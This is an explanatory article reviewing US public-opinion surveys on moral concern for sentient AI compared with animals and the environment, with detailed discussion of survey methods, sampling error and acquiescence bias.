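# Public opinion on moral concern for AI systems and animals

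## What the surveys ask and how to read their percentages

People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the right goals or values, disagree about whose interests those systems should serve. Some think AI should serve only human interests, while others think it should serve the interests of all sentient beings, meaning every being that can feel happiness or suffering. These include many animals and could one day include some AI systems. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asks whether only humans' interests matter for alignment, or whether animals and "other forms of sentient life" count as well.

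Publications on AI ethics differ on whether only humans matter for their own sake. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) starts from what humans need to continue as a species and values other entities only as a means to that end. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* favours a wider view and quotes the Montréal Declaration, a statement of AI principles under which AI must permit "the growth of the well-being of all sentient beings". *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls for developers to weigh human prosperity against the flourishing of animals, and says they may later have to consider the welfare of artificial minds too.

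Gabriel points out that developers cannot align AI with value itself, only with somebody's beliefs about value, and that a community's moral beliefs may be a prudent choice. If so, public opinion matters to how AI is aligned. But most pollsters ask whether AIs or animals deserve concern, or some particular kind of protection, rather than whom AI should work for. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, for instance, asked participants how far their legal system does and should protect the welfare of nine groups, including non-human animals and sentient AI. The Earth Species Project, a group that applies AI to animal communication, came somewhat nearer to the wider question in *What the World Thinks About AI and Animal Communication*, where 60% of respondents thought animals should take part in human democracy in some way. Even that result doesn't show whom respondents want AI to work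 for, since someone can believe that a pig's suffering matters and still want AI that works for people alone.

### Moral concern, the moral circle and sentience

Moral concern for a being, also called moral consideration, means treating its interests as mattering for its own sake. A farmer who keeps hens healthy only because sick hens lay fewer eggs shows no moral concern for them. A person's moral circle is the set of beings they think deserve such concern. A being has sentience if some of its experiences feel good or bad to it, as joy and pain do to humans. Many people think beings belong in the moral circle because they are sentient, but the two ideas are separate, since someone can include a river without thinking it feels anything.

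Much of the US evidence comes from one organisation, the Sentience Institute, which runs two repeated surveys. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey began in 2021 and covers attitudes to AI. The Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) survey began in 2017 and covers animal farming and its alternatives. The institute collected data for both in 2025 (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*).

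Sentience Institute is not a neutral pollster. *Introducing Sentience Institute*, by its founders, Anthis and Anthis (2017), describes a think tank dedicated to expanding humanity's moral circle and to encouraging advocates to use its evidence. In *Our Perspective*, the institute's staff say the moral circle is the main focus of their research and picture it as a set of concentric rings. Beings at the centre have their interests counted in full, beings further out have theirs discounted, and beings outside count for nothing. The staff want every sentient being in the innermost ring, by which they mean giving full weight to each being's own interests, not treating all beings identically. They concede that people's actual moral concern doesn't form neat rings. Americans, for example, honour the bald eagle while giving most other birds little thought. The moral circle that people report in a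 survey may also differ from the one they act on.

The institute's researchers registered their predictions before the first AIMS wave and published their data and code, which makes it hard to pick results after the fact or hide awkward ones. They also predicted less concern for AI than respondents expressed. But the institute's aim could still affect the choice and wording of the questions, and interpreting the percentages depends mostly on wording.

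In the first wave of the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022), respondents read a definition of "robots/AIs" as intelligent entities built by humans, with or without a physical body, now or in the future. The examples were robots, virtual copies of human brains, and computer programs that solve problems. This definition covers both a chess program and a complete simulated person, so two respondents can give the same answer with quite different things in mind. Some items are more specific and name a type of AI, such as a cleaning robot or a personal assistant.

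Many other items concern "sentient robots/AIs", which the researchers defined as those with the capacity for positive and negative experiences. A person can agree that torturing sentient AIs is wrong without believing that any existing chatbot can suffer, which the researchers ask about separately. The researchers did not define "moral circle" or "welfare", and Pauketat and colleagues accept that some of the apparent concern might come from respondents misunderstanding those terms.

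### The answer scale and "no opinion"

A typical AIMS item is the statement "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs." Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, somewhat disagree, somewhat agree, agree or strongly agree, or they can choose "no opinion". The published percentage is the number of people who chose any of the three grades of agreement, divided by the number who chose any of the six grades. It therefore counts "somewhat agree" the same as "strongly agree" and leaves out everyone who chose "no opinion".

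The second point can move a headline by several points. Pauketat, Ladak, Manoli and colleagues (2024) reported that in 2021, 37.2% supported legal rights for sentient AI. That is 37.2% of people with an opinion. The item belongs to a group of nine on policy and activism, and across that group an average of 18.3% of respondents had none. Support among all respondents was therefore roughly

0.372 × (1 − 0.183) ≈ 0.30,

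or 30%, with about 51% opposed and 18% without a view. This is an approximation, because 18.3% is the average for the group and the share for this one item may differ. Had it been 12%, support among everyone would come to 33%; had it been 25%, to 28%.

The correction matters most in comparisons between AI and animals, because only about 4% of respondents had no opinion on the animal items. The table lists the average "no opinion" share for several groups of items in the 2021 wave and shows what a published figure of 50% would be as a share of all respondents.

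| Group of items | Average "no opinion" | A published 50%, as a share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and activism for sentient AI | 18.3% | 40.9% |
| Treatment of sentient AI | 17.0% | 41.5% |
| Caution about developing sentient AI | 14.9% | 42.5% |
| AI as a threat | 10.8% | 44.6% |
| The environment | 5.2% | 47.4% |
| Animals | 4.0% | 48.0% |

If the published percentages for AI policy and for animals were identical, the shares of adults who agree would still differ by about 7 points.

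Leaving these people out is defensible, because they are not opponents. Pauketat and colleagues offered the option partly for respondents who think AI sentience is impossible and find the questions irrelevant. But a sentence that begins "37% of Americans support" needs the other number. When the researchers average several items into an index, they instead score "no opinion" as 4, the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7. The index therefore includes these respondents, and their scores pull the average toward neutral.

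### Who answers

To draw a random sample, also called a probability sample, researchers start with a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as all residential addresses, and randomly choose whom to invite. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) says that such samples were the gold standard of polling for decades, and that online samples of volunteers have become more common because random samples have become expensive.

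AIMS uses a quota sample, which the polling company Ipsos recruited from online panels, whose members sign up to take surveys. Quotas for age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and income made the 1,232 respondents in 2021 resemble the census population. The researchers then weighted the answers to correct the remaining differences. If women were 48% of a sample and 51% of the population, each woman's answer would count as 51/48, or about 1.06 answers. AIMS weights for six traits by raking, which adjusts the weights for one trait after another and repeats the cycle until all six match the population.

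Weighting has a price. When some answers count more than others, the sample carries less information than its size suggests. For 2021 the loss brought 1,232 respondents down to an effective sample of 942. The usual formula for the margin of error, with p for the percentage as a fraction and n for the effective sample, is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a percentage near 50, the margin of error is 3.2 points with an effective sample of 942. The next two waves had effective samples of 1,109 and 1,023, so the margin is about 3 points in all three. Percentages that exclude "no opinion" answers have a smaller base and therefore a larger margin, which is closer to 3.4 points for the legal rights item.

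The formula assumes a random sample. In a random sample of this size, the estimate would fall within 3 points of the truth about 95 times in 100. This isn't guaranteed for volunteers, because people who join survey panels may differ from their neighbours in ways that no quota covers. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) therefore allows a measure of precision for a non-random sample only if the pollster defines it and explains the statistical model and assumptions behind it. An earlier AAPOR task force advised against calling such samples representative at all, according to Research Live's *AAPOR sounds note of caution over non-probability online panels*. The AIMS reports do use the phrase "nationally representative", which is safest to read as "matched to the census on six traits".

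### How large the errors can be

*Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports a 2021 study by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organisation. Pew put the same questions to nearly 30,000 adults in three random-sample panels and three opt-in samples with quotas, then checked the answers against 28 figures from government surveys and official records. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average, and the random panels by 2.6. Among people who gave their age as 18 to 29, the errors were 11.2 points for the opt-in samples and 3.6 for the random panels, based on the 25 figures available by age.

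Much of this seems to come from what Pew's staff call bogus respondents, who rush through surveys for the reward and tend to answer "Yes" to everything. Some 8% of opt-in respondents, and 15% of those who claimed to be young adults, said "Yes" to at least 10 of 16 questions, compared with 1 to 2% on the random panels. Many of those who claimed to be young adults probably were not. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* explains that weighting cannot correct the error because weights rely on the age and ethnicity people report, and these respondents misreport both.

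The effect is much larger for rare opinions than for common ones. Suppose 8% of a sample agree with every statement. A view held by 3% of the sincere respondents will then appear at about 11%, while a view held by half of them will appear at 54%. The distortion was larger in an opt-in poll of December 2023, in which 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that the figure was 3% when Pew repeated the question on its own random panel.

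Screening out bogus respondents helps somewhat. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, planted trap questions in a survey of 11,114 adults, 10% of whom claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Removing everyone who failed at least one trap question cut the share of respondents who answered yes indiscriminately from 7% to 1%. Another sign of bogus responding, a bias toward whichever answer appeared first on the screen, fell less, from 7 points to 3.

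The Pew tests don't establish that the AIMS totals are off by 6 points, because they used other panels and mostly factual questions. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods, says that opt-in and random polls may give similar results when they measure the opinion of all adults. She identifies young adults and rare behaviours as the problem areas. An AIMS figure for the whole country is therefore more trustworthy than a claim that young people care more about AI than old people do.

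*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares answers to the 2024 AIMS questions from the usual Ipsos sample and from 1,510 people on Prolific, a recruitment platform popular with academics. Both samples had quotas and weights, yet answers differed significantly on 82% of items. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI was 66% in one sample and 57% in the other, a gap three times the nominal margin of error. Measured traits such as age, income, politics and exposure to AI explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern. The Ipsos sample matched the census on more traits, which is a reason to prefer it, but neither sample was random and the comparison cannot show which was more accurate.

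Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that pollsters should stop treating random selection as a sign of accuracy. They work for Verasight, which sells both random-sample and opt-in surveys, and Pew has a stake in the random panel it runs. One result in Pew's study supports their argument. All three random panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while the opt-in samples came within about 3.

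### Agreement out of habit or politeness

Sincere answers can also mislead. Acquiescence bias is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, and Pew Research Center describes it as strongest where people have no opinion or find the question confusing. This matters for AIMS because sentient AI is an unfamiliar subject and the survey consists largely of statements to agree or disagree with. Respondents also tend to give the answer they think a decent person would give, which is called socially desirable answering, and few people want to say they favour torture, even of a machine.

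Pauketat and colleagues raise both possibilities, politeness and acquiescence, but find some reassurance in respondents' endorsement of less generous statements, such as that AIs should be subservient to humans. This is decent evidence that politeness isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't count against acquiescence, since someone who habitually agrees would endorse both kinds of statement. Items with low agreement provide a better check. Only about a quarter of those with an opinion agreed that the welfare of AIs is among the most important social issues, so at most a quarter of them can have been agreeing with everything. Milder acquiescence could still raise agreement on many items by a few points each. The standard test is to give a random half of the sample the opposite statement ("I oppose granting legal rights") and see whether the two halves imply the same level of support.

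## Repeated national surveys on moral concern for AI

Sentience Institute recruits a new sample of US adults for each AIMS wave. It surveyed 1,232 people in late 2021, 1,169 in spring 2023 and 1,099 in late 2024. In mid-2023 it also surveyed another 1,099 people for a one-time supplement that focused more on AI safety and regulation. Pauketat and colleagues published the 2024 results, the newest covered below, in February 2026. Pauketat also mentions a further wave and supplement in 2025. Most of the figures for individual statements come from 2021 and 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

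### Which protections people support

Far more Americans condemn cruelty to sentient AIs than support giving them legal rights. In 2021, Pauketat and colleagues found that 81.6% of people with an opinion wanted sentient AIs protected from anyone who enjoys hurting them. In 2023 the figure was about 77%, and 76.4% agreed that torturing sentient AIs is wrong. Only 37.7% supported legal rights, and 35.6% would consider joining a demonstration against mistreatment, according to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), a paper on the 2021 and 2023 data.

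The table shows agreement with five statements. The last column comes from the supplement, in which the researchers left out the word "sentient".

| Statement | Sentient AIs, 2021 | Sentient AIs, 2023 | All AIs, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They deserve respect | 74.9% | 71.1% | 55.7% |
| Damaging them physically without their consent is wrong | 67.8% | 65.1% | 46.2% |
| I support welfare standards for them | 59.0% | 57.5% | 42.9% |
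| They belong in the moral circle | 48.3% | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| I support legal rights for them | 37.2% | 37.7% | 26.8% |

Because 14.5% had no opinion on legal rights in 2021, support among all respondents was about 32%.

People can oppose cruelty to AIs without being concerned for the AIs. The most popular statement in 2021, with 87.6% agreement, was that it is wrong to blackmail people by threatening to harm AIs they care about, but the main victim in that case is a human. Pauketat and colleagues wonder how much of the agreement comes from general reactions to words like "blackmail" and "torture". Statements about ordinary uses of AI are probably more informative, because protecting AIs in those cases might require people to give something up. In 2023, 47.9% supported a global ban on using sentient AIs for labour without their consent, and 45.2% thought reprogramming them without consent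 was wrong. Even these answers are hard to interpret, since some respondents may not see how a machine could consent to anything.

Agreement was 27 points lower for the moral circle than for respect, even though someone who thinks that a being deserves respect and that torturing it is wrong has presumably already included it in their moral circle. Many respondents had probably never seen the term, so confusion over undefined terms can lower the apparent level of concern as well as raise it.

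In 2021, 80.1% of respondents with an opinion also agreed that "robots/AIs should be subservient to humans". Counting people with no opinion, about 69% of the whole sample endorsed subservience and about 62% endorsed respect for sentient AIs, so at least three in ten endorsed both. Many Americans seem to think that AIs should serve humans but shouldn't be mistreated. The subservience item doesn't mention sentience, and some of these people might have answered differently about an AI that could suffer. Still, *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), the report on the supplement, found no clear relationship between endorsing subservience and concern for how people treat AIs.

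### What forecasters expected

For each of their predictions about the first wave, the institute's researchers gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, 2022) reports that 53 of the 77 results (69%) fell inside these ranges. The researchers underestimated 18 of the other 24.

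In March 2022, the institute also asked users of the forecasting platform Metaculus to predict five of the results before it published them. Between 30 and 47 people forecast each result.

| Statement or question | Median forecast | 2021 result |
|---|---|---|
| I support a global ban on developing sentient AI | 24.4% | 57.7% |
| I support legal rights for sentient AIs | 14.8% | 37.2% |
| AI welfare is one of the most important social issues in the world | 3.7% | 30.3% |
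| AIs may harm future generations | 65.7% | 69.2% |
| Could AIs ever be sentient? ("Yes") | 38.6% | 34.8% |

Some forecasters may have expected the percentages to include people with no opinion. With those people included, the first three results are 48%, 32% and 27%, still far above the forecasts.

The result on AI welfare is the hardest to take at face value. Few Americans had probably thought much about AI welfare in 2021, so it would be surprising if more than a quarter sincerely ranked it among the world's most important issues. Even if 8% of the sample agreed with every statement, as in Pew's opt-in samples, that would raise a true figure of 3.7% to only about 11%. The rest of the gap must have another explanation. For example, people may have chosen "somewhat agree" because the statement sounded kind, or forecasters may have underestimated the public. I suspect both, but the data cannot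 separate them.

### Whether concern rose from 2021 to 2023

Sentience Institute's *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, a short summary of the 2021 and 2023 results, reports a significant increase in moral concern for AI. The increase was in one measure, the average of respondents' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of how much moral concern they should show for eleven types of AI. In 2023, exact digital copies of human brains got the highest rating (3.43), followed by human-like companion robots (3.34). Complex language algorithms, the closest item to a chatbot, got 2.90, and video game characters got the lowest rating (2.46).

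The changes were small. Concern for digital copies of human brains rose from 3.33 to 3.43, and concern for video game characters did not change. The institute's two analyses differ on which increases were significant. In their web report on the 2023 wave, Pauketat and colleagues compared 93 items and indices and found nine significant changes. Among the eleven types of AI, only the animal-like companion robot showed a significant increase. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* reports significant increases for ten of the eleven.

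The web report and the academic paper use the same survey answers, so their disagreement is about statistics. Even if public opinion had not changed, a test with the usual 5% threshold would flag about five of 93 comparisons by chance. The web report therefore counts a change only if it survives a correction for the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among results declared significant. For the academic paper, the researchers used a regression to test whether the average answer to each item changed over time, and flagged every change with a p-value below 0.05. They then checked that these changes survived a false discovery rate of 10%, meaning they would accept about one false alarm in every ten flagged changes.

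The increase in the combined rating is more convincing than any increase in a single rating, because its p-value was below 0.001 and averaging eleven answers reduces noise. So people probably rated AIs a little higher in 2023.

Agreement with the general statements, by contrast, did not change significantly on any item, and it fell on several. It fell by 3.8 points on respect and 3.7 on inclusion in the moral circle, and rose by half a point on legal rights. The margin of error for a difference between these two waves is more than 4 points, so the falls could easily be due to chance. Pauketat and colleagues speculate that fear of AI may be eroding support for protecting it, since the share who thought AIs might harm them personally rose from 50.7% to 58.7% over the same period. That rise was significant, but it is not yet clear that support for protection has fallen.

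A simpler explanation for the mismatch is that the eleven ratings cover robots and programs as people imagine them, while the statements are mostly about AIs that respondents must assume are sentient. Between 2021 and 2023, people came to attribute more mental capacity to existing AIs. On a 0-to-100 scale, the average rating for analytical thinking rose from 62.7 to 67.1 and the rating for having feelings from 33.7 to 36.5. Someone who has just discovered ChatGPT might well feel more concern for AIs in general without changing their view of how to treat an AI that can suffer.

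The 2024 results fit this only partly. The average of four ratings of AI minds rose from 45.5 in 2021 to 48.6 in 2023, then fell to 45.6 in 2024. Average concern for the eleven types of AI barely changed between 2023 and 2024, moving from 2.95 to 2.94. The 2024 averages are unweighted, but this should make little difference because that sample already matched the census closely. Concern seems to have levelled off after a small rise, even though AI systems kept improving.

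The share who believe that some existing AI is sentient has barely changed either. It was 18% in 2021, 19% in 2023 and 17% in 2024. In 2024, 45% said no and 38% were not sure. In 2023, about 10% thought that ChatGPT was sentient. That year, 25.6% of people aged 18 to 35 believed that sentient AIs already existed, compared with 10.7% of those aged 55 or over. This age gap may be unreliable, because it depends on young people in online panels answering "Yes", which is where Pew found the most bogus responses.

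All these answers may also be out of date. In late 2024, only 29% of the sample said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI, and 48% reported none of the experiences with AI the researchers listed.

### Support for banning sentient AI

Among the AIMS results on sentient AI, the largest change is in support for a global ban on developing it, which rose from 57.7% in 2021 to 61.5% in the main 2023 survey and 66% in 2024. The increase from 2021 to 2023 was borderline, with a p-value of 0.046 before adjustment and 0.1005 after, just above the researchers' cutoff of 0.1. The full 8-point increase from 2021 to 2024 is well outside the margin of error for a difference, which is about 5 points.

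The supplement gives a higher figure for 2023, 69.5%, although the researchers asked the identical question within a few months of the main survey. The supplement focused more on AI's risks to humans, including extinction, which may have made respondents more cautious. A question's context can apparently affect answers as much as three years of news about AI.

People could want this ban because they fear sentient machines or because they are concerned for the AIs themselves, and the evidence points more toward fear. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on creating artificial experience because it could bring vast new suffering into the world. His proposal partly inspired the AIMS questions.

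Pauketat and colleagues combined the sentience ban with bans on AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids into an index of caution. In 2021 this index did not correlate with moral consideration of sentient AIs, but it did correlate with seeing AI as a threat. More cautious people also expected the welfare of AIs to matter less as a social issue in the future. In the supplement, caution correlated negatively with concern for how people treat AIs. More people supported the ban on hybrids (67.8% in the main 2023 survey) than the ban on sentient AI, and it is hard to see support for the hybrid ban as a wish to spare AIs from suffering.

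The 2021 correlation might overstate how much the ban's supporters favored protections for AI, because people who habitually agree with survey statements will agree with both bans and protections. Without these respondents, the correlation might have been negative in 2021 too.

However, an average correlation near zero could still mean that some people want the ban out of compassion and others out of fear. The researchers could find out by asking supporters for their reasons. Until someone does, the 66% figure is good evidence that Americans are wary of sentient AI, but not that they care about it.

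### How much the word "sentient" matters

In 2023, the researchers asked respondents about ten statements, which referred to sentient AIs in the main survey and to all AIs in the supplement. Agreement was higher for sentient AIs on all ten. The difference was largest for physical damage without consent, at 18.9 points, and smallest for supporting campaigns against exploitation, at 2.8 points, where the confidence interval (−1.8 to 7.3 points) includes zero.

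These differences look like evidence that people care about sentience in particular, but respondents were not randomly assigned to the two wordings. Each wording appeared in a separate survey with different respondents, and one survey was framed around morality and the other around risk and safety. The questions about the three bans were worded the same in both surveys, so they give a rough idea of how much the change of survey matters. Support for the bans was 4.5 to 8 points higher in the supplement. If the risk framing can raise support for a ban by 8 points, it could plausibly lower sympathy for AIs by a similar amount, and then the smaller differences would not be evidence that the word "sentient" had any effect. The differences of 15 points or more are harder to explain this way.

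Some answers in the supplement also suggest that the capacity to suffer matters to people. Pauketat and colleagues asked what people should do if a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, developed the capacity to suffer. Of those with an opinion, 67.9% agreed that we must not cause it unnecessary suffering, and 56.9% that we must pay more attention to such models' welfare. Only 42.9% of the same sample supported welfare standards for AIs in general. The questions' wording differed in other ways too, but at least the respondents and framing were the same.

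Even without the word, 60.7% agreed that torturing AIs is wrong. Perhaps "torture" already implies a victim who can feel it. A randomised experiment would settle most of this cheaply by giving each version to half of one sample and changing nothing else.

### Checks on acquiescence and on the sample

To check for acquiescence, the institute's researchers included a reversed question in the supplement, though it was about regulation rather than moral concern. 71.0% agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", and 36.7% agreed with the opposite statement, "I oppose" such regulation. If everyone had answered consistently, the second figure would have been 29.0%.

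The excess is about 8 points. If acquiescence inflates both answers equally, true support for regulation is about 67%, 4 points below the published figure. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* concludes that a substantial majority supports slowing AI down even after allowing for acquiescence, and that seems right. The same correction would reduce support for legal rights for sentient AIs from 37.7% to about 34%. The correction for legal rights could be larger, though, since most Americans have surely thought less about AI rights than about government regulation.

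The choice of sample makes a bigger difference. In the 2024 comparison of Prolific with Ipsos, average moral concern for the eleven types of AI was 2.51 in the Prolific sample and 2.94 in the Ipsos sample. That 0.43 gap is about four times the rise in concern for digital copies of human brains between 2021 and 2023.

Measured traits explained only 4.3% of the gap, or about 0.02 points. Pauketat and colleagues estimated this with Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition, which calculates how far two averages would differ if the samples differed only in those traits, and treats the rest of the gap as unexplained. Prolific users expressed less concern about the treatment of sentient AIs, although their traits predicted more. They were more liberal and had more exposure to AI, both of which were associated with greater concern.

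The Ipsos respondents scored higher on every measure the researchers compared in this way. They saw more mind in AI, felt more concern for it and felt more threatened by it. They were also more willing both to protect sentient AIs and to ban them. A greater tendency to agree with statements, or to move every slider to the right, would produce this pattern. If that is the reason, the Prolific results are more accurate and AIMS overstates Americans' concern for AI. However, only 35% of the Ipsos sample said that sentient AI is possible, compared with 41% on Prolific, which does not fit this explanation well.

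## Surveys that compare AI with animals and other groups

Someone who agrees with every statement, or moves every slider to the right, does this for both animals and AIs. When the same people answer the same question about both, much of the error from this habit cancels out, so the gap between the two answers is usually more trustworthy than either answer alone. Researchers have made this comparison in at least four US surveys, and in all four, people showed much more concern for animals than for AI.

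### The AIMS questions on animals and the environment

In 2021 and 2023, Pauketat and colleagues asked AIMS respondents whether sentient AIs, animals and the environment each "deserve to be included in the moral circle". They also asked whether the welfare of each is "one of the most important social issues in the world today". AIs scored far below animals and the environment on both questions.

The researchers measured the differences with generalised eta squared, which is the share of the variation in answers that depends on which of the three groups the question names. In 2021, this share was 24% for the moral circle and 34% for the importance of welfare. In 2023, Pauketat and colleagues found 25% and 29%. When they asked about moral concern for eleven types of AI, the type accounted for only about 5% of the variation. Whether a being is an AI or an animal seems to matter much more to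 people than what kind of AI it is.

A rough conversion makes the gap easier to picture. Suppose people rated animals and the environment equally, and rated AIs lower by d standard deviations. Then

(2/9)d² / (1 + (2/9)d²) = 0.24,

which gives d ≈ 1.2. If the answers followed a bell curve, the average rating for animals would be higher than about 88% of the ratings for sentient AIs. For the importance of welfare in 2021, the same calculation gives 1.5 standard deviations and 93%. Answers on a seven-point scale don't really follow a bell curve, so these figures are only a guide.

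The welfare question isn't a perfect match because it refers to AIs in general rather than sentient ones, so some respondents may have been thinking of existing machines. But the comparison scores "no opinion" as the midpoint, and many more people had no opinion on AI than on animals. Most of those with a view disagreed that AI welfare is a top issue, so this scoring raises the average for AI and makes the gap look smaller than it is.

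### Whether concern spreads from animals to AI

People who showed more concern for animals also tended to show more for the environment and for AIs. Being vegan predicted more concern for AI in a regression that included income, education and other traits. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that this could reflect spillover, in which concern for one group leads to concern for another, but caution that their data cannot establish causes.

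The correlation may arise simply because compassionate people care about both animals and AIs, without either concern causing the other. Acquiescence is also a bigger problem here than in the comparison of averages because it raises a respondent's scores for both groups, which creates a correlation between the scores but leaves the gap between them roughly unchanged.

The result for vegans has a further weakness because vegans are rare. If 2% of sincere respondents are vegan, and 5% of the sample choose at random among five diets, about a third of the people recorded as vegan will have chosen that answer at random.

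To test for spillover directly, researchers could show a random half of a sample information about animal suffering, then ask everyone about AI. If concern spreads, that half should express more concern for AIs. But even if concern does spread, the size of the gap shows that many people include animals in their moral circle and leave sentient AIs out.

### Legal protection for nine groups

*Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (2021) shows how the ranking of AI and animals changes with the kind of protection. It analysed answers from 1,061 US adults recruited through Prolific. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the law protects each of nine groups and how much it should. They then said whether each group includes at least some "persons" whom the law should protect, and whether it should have the right to sue in at least some cases.

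| Group | Protection now | Protection wanted | Includes persons | Right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 61.9 | 93.7 | 90.7% | 90.6% |
| The environment | 40.4 | 84.8 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Animals | 40.8 | 73.0 | 48.1% | 47.7% |
| People in the next 100 years | 34.4 | 70.0 | 64.1% | 43.8% |
| People outside the country | 38.6 | 67.8 | 80.2% | 71.3% |
| Unions | 50.2 | 67.7 | 74.6% | 82.2% |
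| People in the far future | 24.9 | 63.0 | 61.8% | 41.4% |
| Sentient AI | 23.8 | 50.0 | 33.4% | 34.9% |
| Corporations | 79.7 | 48.1 | 54.0% | 66.7% |

Sentient AI ranked last on personhood and the right to sue, and second to last on how much protection respondents wanted for it. Animals ranked third on protection, ahead of people in other countries, but eighth on personhood and sixth on the right to sue.

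These rankings suggest that support for legal status is a poor measure of moral concern. Participants wanted less protection for corporations than for any other group, yet two-thirds would let corporations sue. People presumably think of lawsuits as something for organisations and competent adults. Low support for AI rights could partly reflect the same assumption, so some people who oppose those rights may still care about AI suffering.

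The percentages for personhood and the right to sue are shares of all respondents, including those who answered "it depends" or something similar. They are close to the roughly 32% of all AIMS respondents who supported legal rights for sentient AI in the same year. This similarity is reassuring because the surveys used different panels and wording.

The paper also argues that people may see sentient AI as more neglected than almost any other group, because the ratio of protection wanted to current protection was unusually high. However, ratios are large whenever the starting figure is small. Participants wanted an increase of 26 points for sentient AI, compared with 32 for animals and 44 for the environment. The meaning of current protection for sentient AI is also unclear, because participants had to assume that such AI exists.

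Liberals wanted more protection for sentient AI than conservatives did and were more likely to consider some sentient AIs persons, though the two groups did not differ significantly on the right to sue. People outside the United States are also reluctant to give AI legal status. Earlier research cited in the paper found that only minorities in Japan, China and Thailand favoured any legal rights for robots.

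### Existing AIs compared with ants and rocks

People might rank sentient AI low because they struggle to imagine it. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* by asking about 14 real AI systems and 12 other entities, ranging from a rock to an adult human. Their 975 US participants, also from Prolific, each saw a random 13 of the 26 entities, with a picture and a two-sentence description of each.

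Participants rated each entity from 0 to 100 on its capacity for pain and pleasure, which the researchers call experience. They also rated how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserves. The researchers averaged these two answers to measure moral patiency, the capacity to be treated rightly or wrongly.

All 14 AIs scored above a rock (11.7) on moral patiency but below an ant (the lowest-rated animal), a river and a corporation. An adult human scored 95.4. The AIs' ratings ranged from 18.4 for the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to 35.9 for Jennie, a lifelike robot puppy. The chatbots ChatGPT, Replika and Wysa scored below the humanoid robot Sophia and a self-driving Tesla.

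The four highest-rated AIs all have physical bodies. The researchers' supplementary analysis suggests that concern for the owners of AIs such as a Tesla doesn't explain the results. Participants gave ChatGPT about the same rating for experience as a rock.

AIs scored higher on moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong. Participants rated ChatGPT about the same as a cat, and the Tesla about the same as a chimpanzee. People seem more willing to hold an AI responsible for harm than to protect it from harm.

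An exploratory regression by Ladak and colleagues across all 26 entities provides some evidence on whether people discount AIs because they are artificial or because they seem to feel nothing. When people perceived no mind in either entity, an AI scored about 18 points lower on moral patiency than a non-AI. If people gave both entities a score of 50 for experience and 50 for the ability to plan and act, the model predicts a gap of 7 points. This suggests that much of the discount would disappear if AIs seemed to have richer minds.

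That prediction extrapolates well beyond the data, though, since no AI averaged more than 17 on experience. The river also complicates the comparison, because people rated it high on moral patiency but thought it had almost no mind. A more direct approach is to ask people to suppose that an AI can feel.

### What AI researchers and the public think AIs with experiences deserve

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 US adults from Prolific and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. It defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, from which one perceives and feels things. This is broader than sentience, because a being could see colours without enjoying or suffering anything.

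The AI researchers had all published at leading venues, and more than half lived outside North America, mostly in Europe and Asia. Only 6.2% of those who received the invitation took part. The invitation mentioned AI but not subjective experience, so the survey is less likely to have attracted mainly people who care about AI minds.

The median AI researcher put the probability that AI already had subjective experience at 1%, and the median member of the public put it at 5%. For the year 2100, the medians rose to 70% and 60%, respectively. In both groups, the median respondent would need to be about two-thirds confident that an AI had subjective experience before giving it some moral consideration.

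Participants also rated how much eight capacities contribute to a being's claim to moral consideration, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("a great deal"). The AI researchers rated emotions highest (2.96), followed by the capacity for positive or negative experiences (2.93) and self-awareness (2.90). The public rated self-awareness highest (2.87), followed by emotions (2.80) and positive or negative experiences (2.76). Both groups rated intelligence lowest, but the researchers gave it 1.58 and the public 2.35, so the public's ratings varied less across the capacities. Both groups gave weight to sentience, but also to other capacities such as self-awareness.

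The most useful question for comparing AI with animals was whether society should protect the welfare of six groups "for their own sake", which is close to the definition of moral concern. The table shows the share of all respondents who agreed, counting neutral and "I don't know" answers in the total.

| Group | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.6% | 97.7% |
| Animals | 91.2% | 91.0% |
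| The environment | 90.8% | 89.8% |
| Businesses and organisations | 48.6% | 47.3% |
| AI with subjective experience | 42.9% | 45.8% |
| AI without subjective experience | 21.6% | 11.9% |

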